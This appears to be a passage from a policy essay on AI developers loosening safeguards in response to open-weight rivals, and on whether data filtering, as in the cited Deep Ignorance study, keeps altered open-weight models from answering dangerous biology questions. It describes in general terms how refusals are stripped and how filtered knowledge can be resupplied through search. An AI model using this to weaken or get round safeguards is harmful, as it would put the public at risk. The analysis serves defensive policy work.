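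OpenAI's condition requires it to stay more protective than its rival. This limits the spiral between companies with similar rules, because neither can drop below the other if both comply. The condition offers almost no protection when the rival is an altered open-weight model, because even a very weak filter is more protective than none. The only serious limit would then be OpenAI's judgment of the overall risk, which it would be making about its own product while under commercial pressure.

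A developer that wanted to loosen its rules could exploit uncertainty about the capability gap by choosing the comparison that suits it. An open-weight model can look four months behind on public tests and ten months behind on private ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both in tests of building attacks. Only the first result would support invoking a rival-release clause. An outside body such as AISI or CAISI would be better placed to decide whether two models are comparable, and it should do so one subject at a time, because parity in hacking would not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic should relax their biology safeguards.

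### Can open-weight developers make removal harder?

The objection that people can simply switch to uncensored models would be much weaker if open-weight models stayed safe after people altered them. Ordinary refusal training doesn't keep them safe, because it trains a model to refuse harmful requests without erasing the information needed to answer them. Once someone removes the refusals, the model will answer those requests competently.

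O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of several models by removing texts about dual-use biology from the training data before training them from scratch. The stricter filter relied on a list of keywords alone and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Another version used a classifier to review some of the documents the keywords flagged, so that fewer harmless texts were lost. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks.

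The filtered models had much less knowledge of the prohibited topics, and restoring it was hard. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. An uncensored copy of such a model would answer a dangerous question, but it would lack the knowledge to answer well.

The models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A second technique helped with that weakness, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every combination of attacks. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the test used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A much larger model might use the ordinary biology that remained to work out some of what the filter removed.

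Filtering training data is probably less suitable for hacking than for biology. A model learns to find flaws largely from the same code that teaches it to program, so removing that code would ruin its programming ability, one of the main things customers pay for. Dangerous biology is a narrower subject, but filtering it out also removes it for vaccine researchers. A closed developer can unlock biology for a vetted laboratory. An open-weight developer would have to train a separate unfiltered model and keep its weights private.

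Some open-weight developers have tried restricting access to their models. In mid-August 2026, according to Axios, Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. By the end of the month, the weights were public. A restriction of a few weeks gives defenders much less time than the existing lag between open and closed models does.

AISI concluded in July that no current approach makes open-weight models safe, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Competition makes even that reduction hard to achieve. If most open-weight developers filtered their training data but one equally capable rival did not, people who make uncensored models would build on the rival's model. Each developer that filtered would lose some biology customers, but the public would get most of the benefit only once every strong developer did the same.
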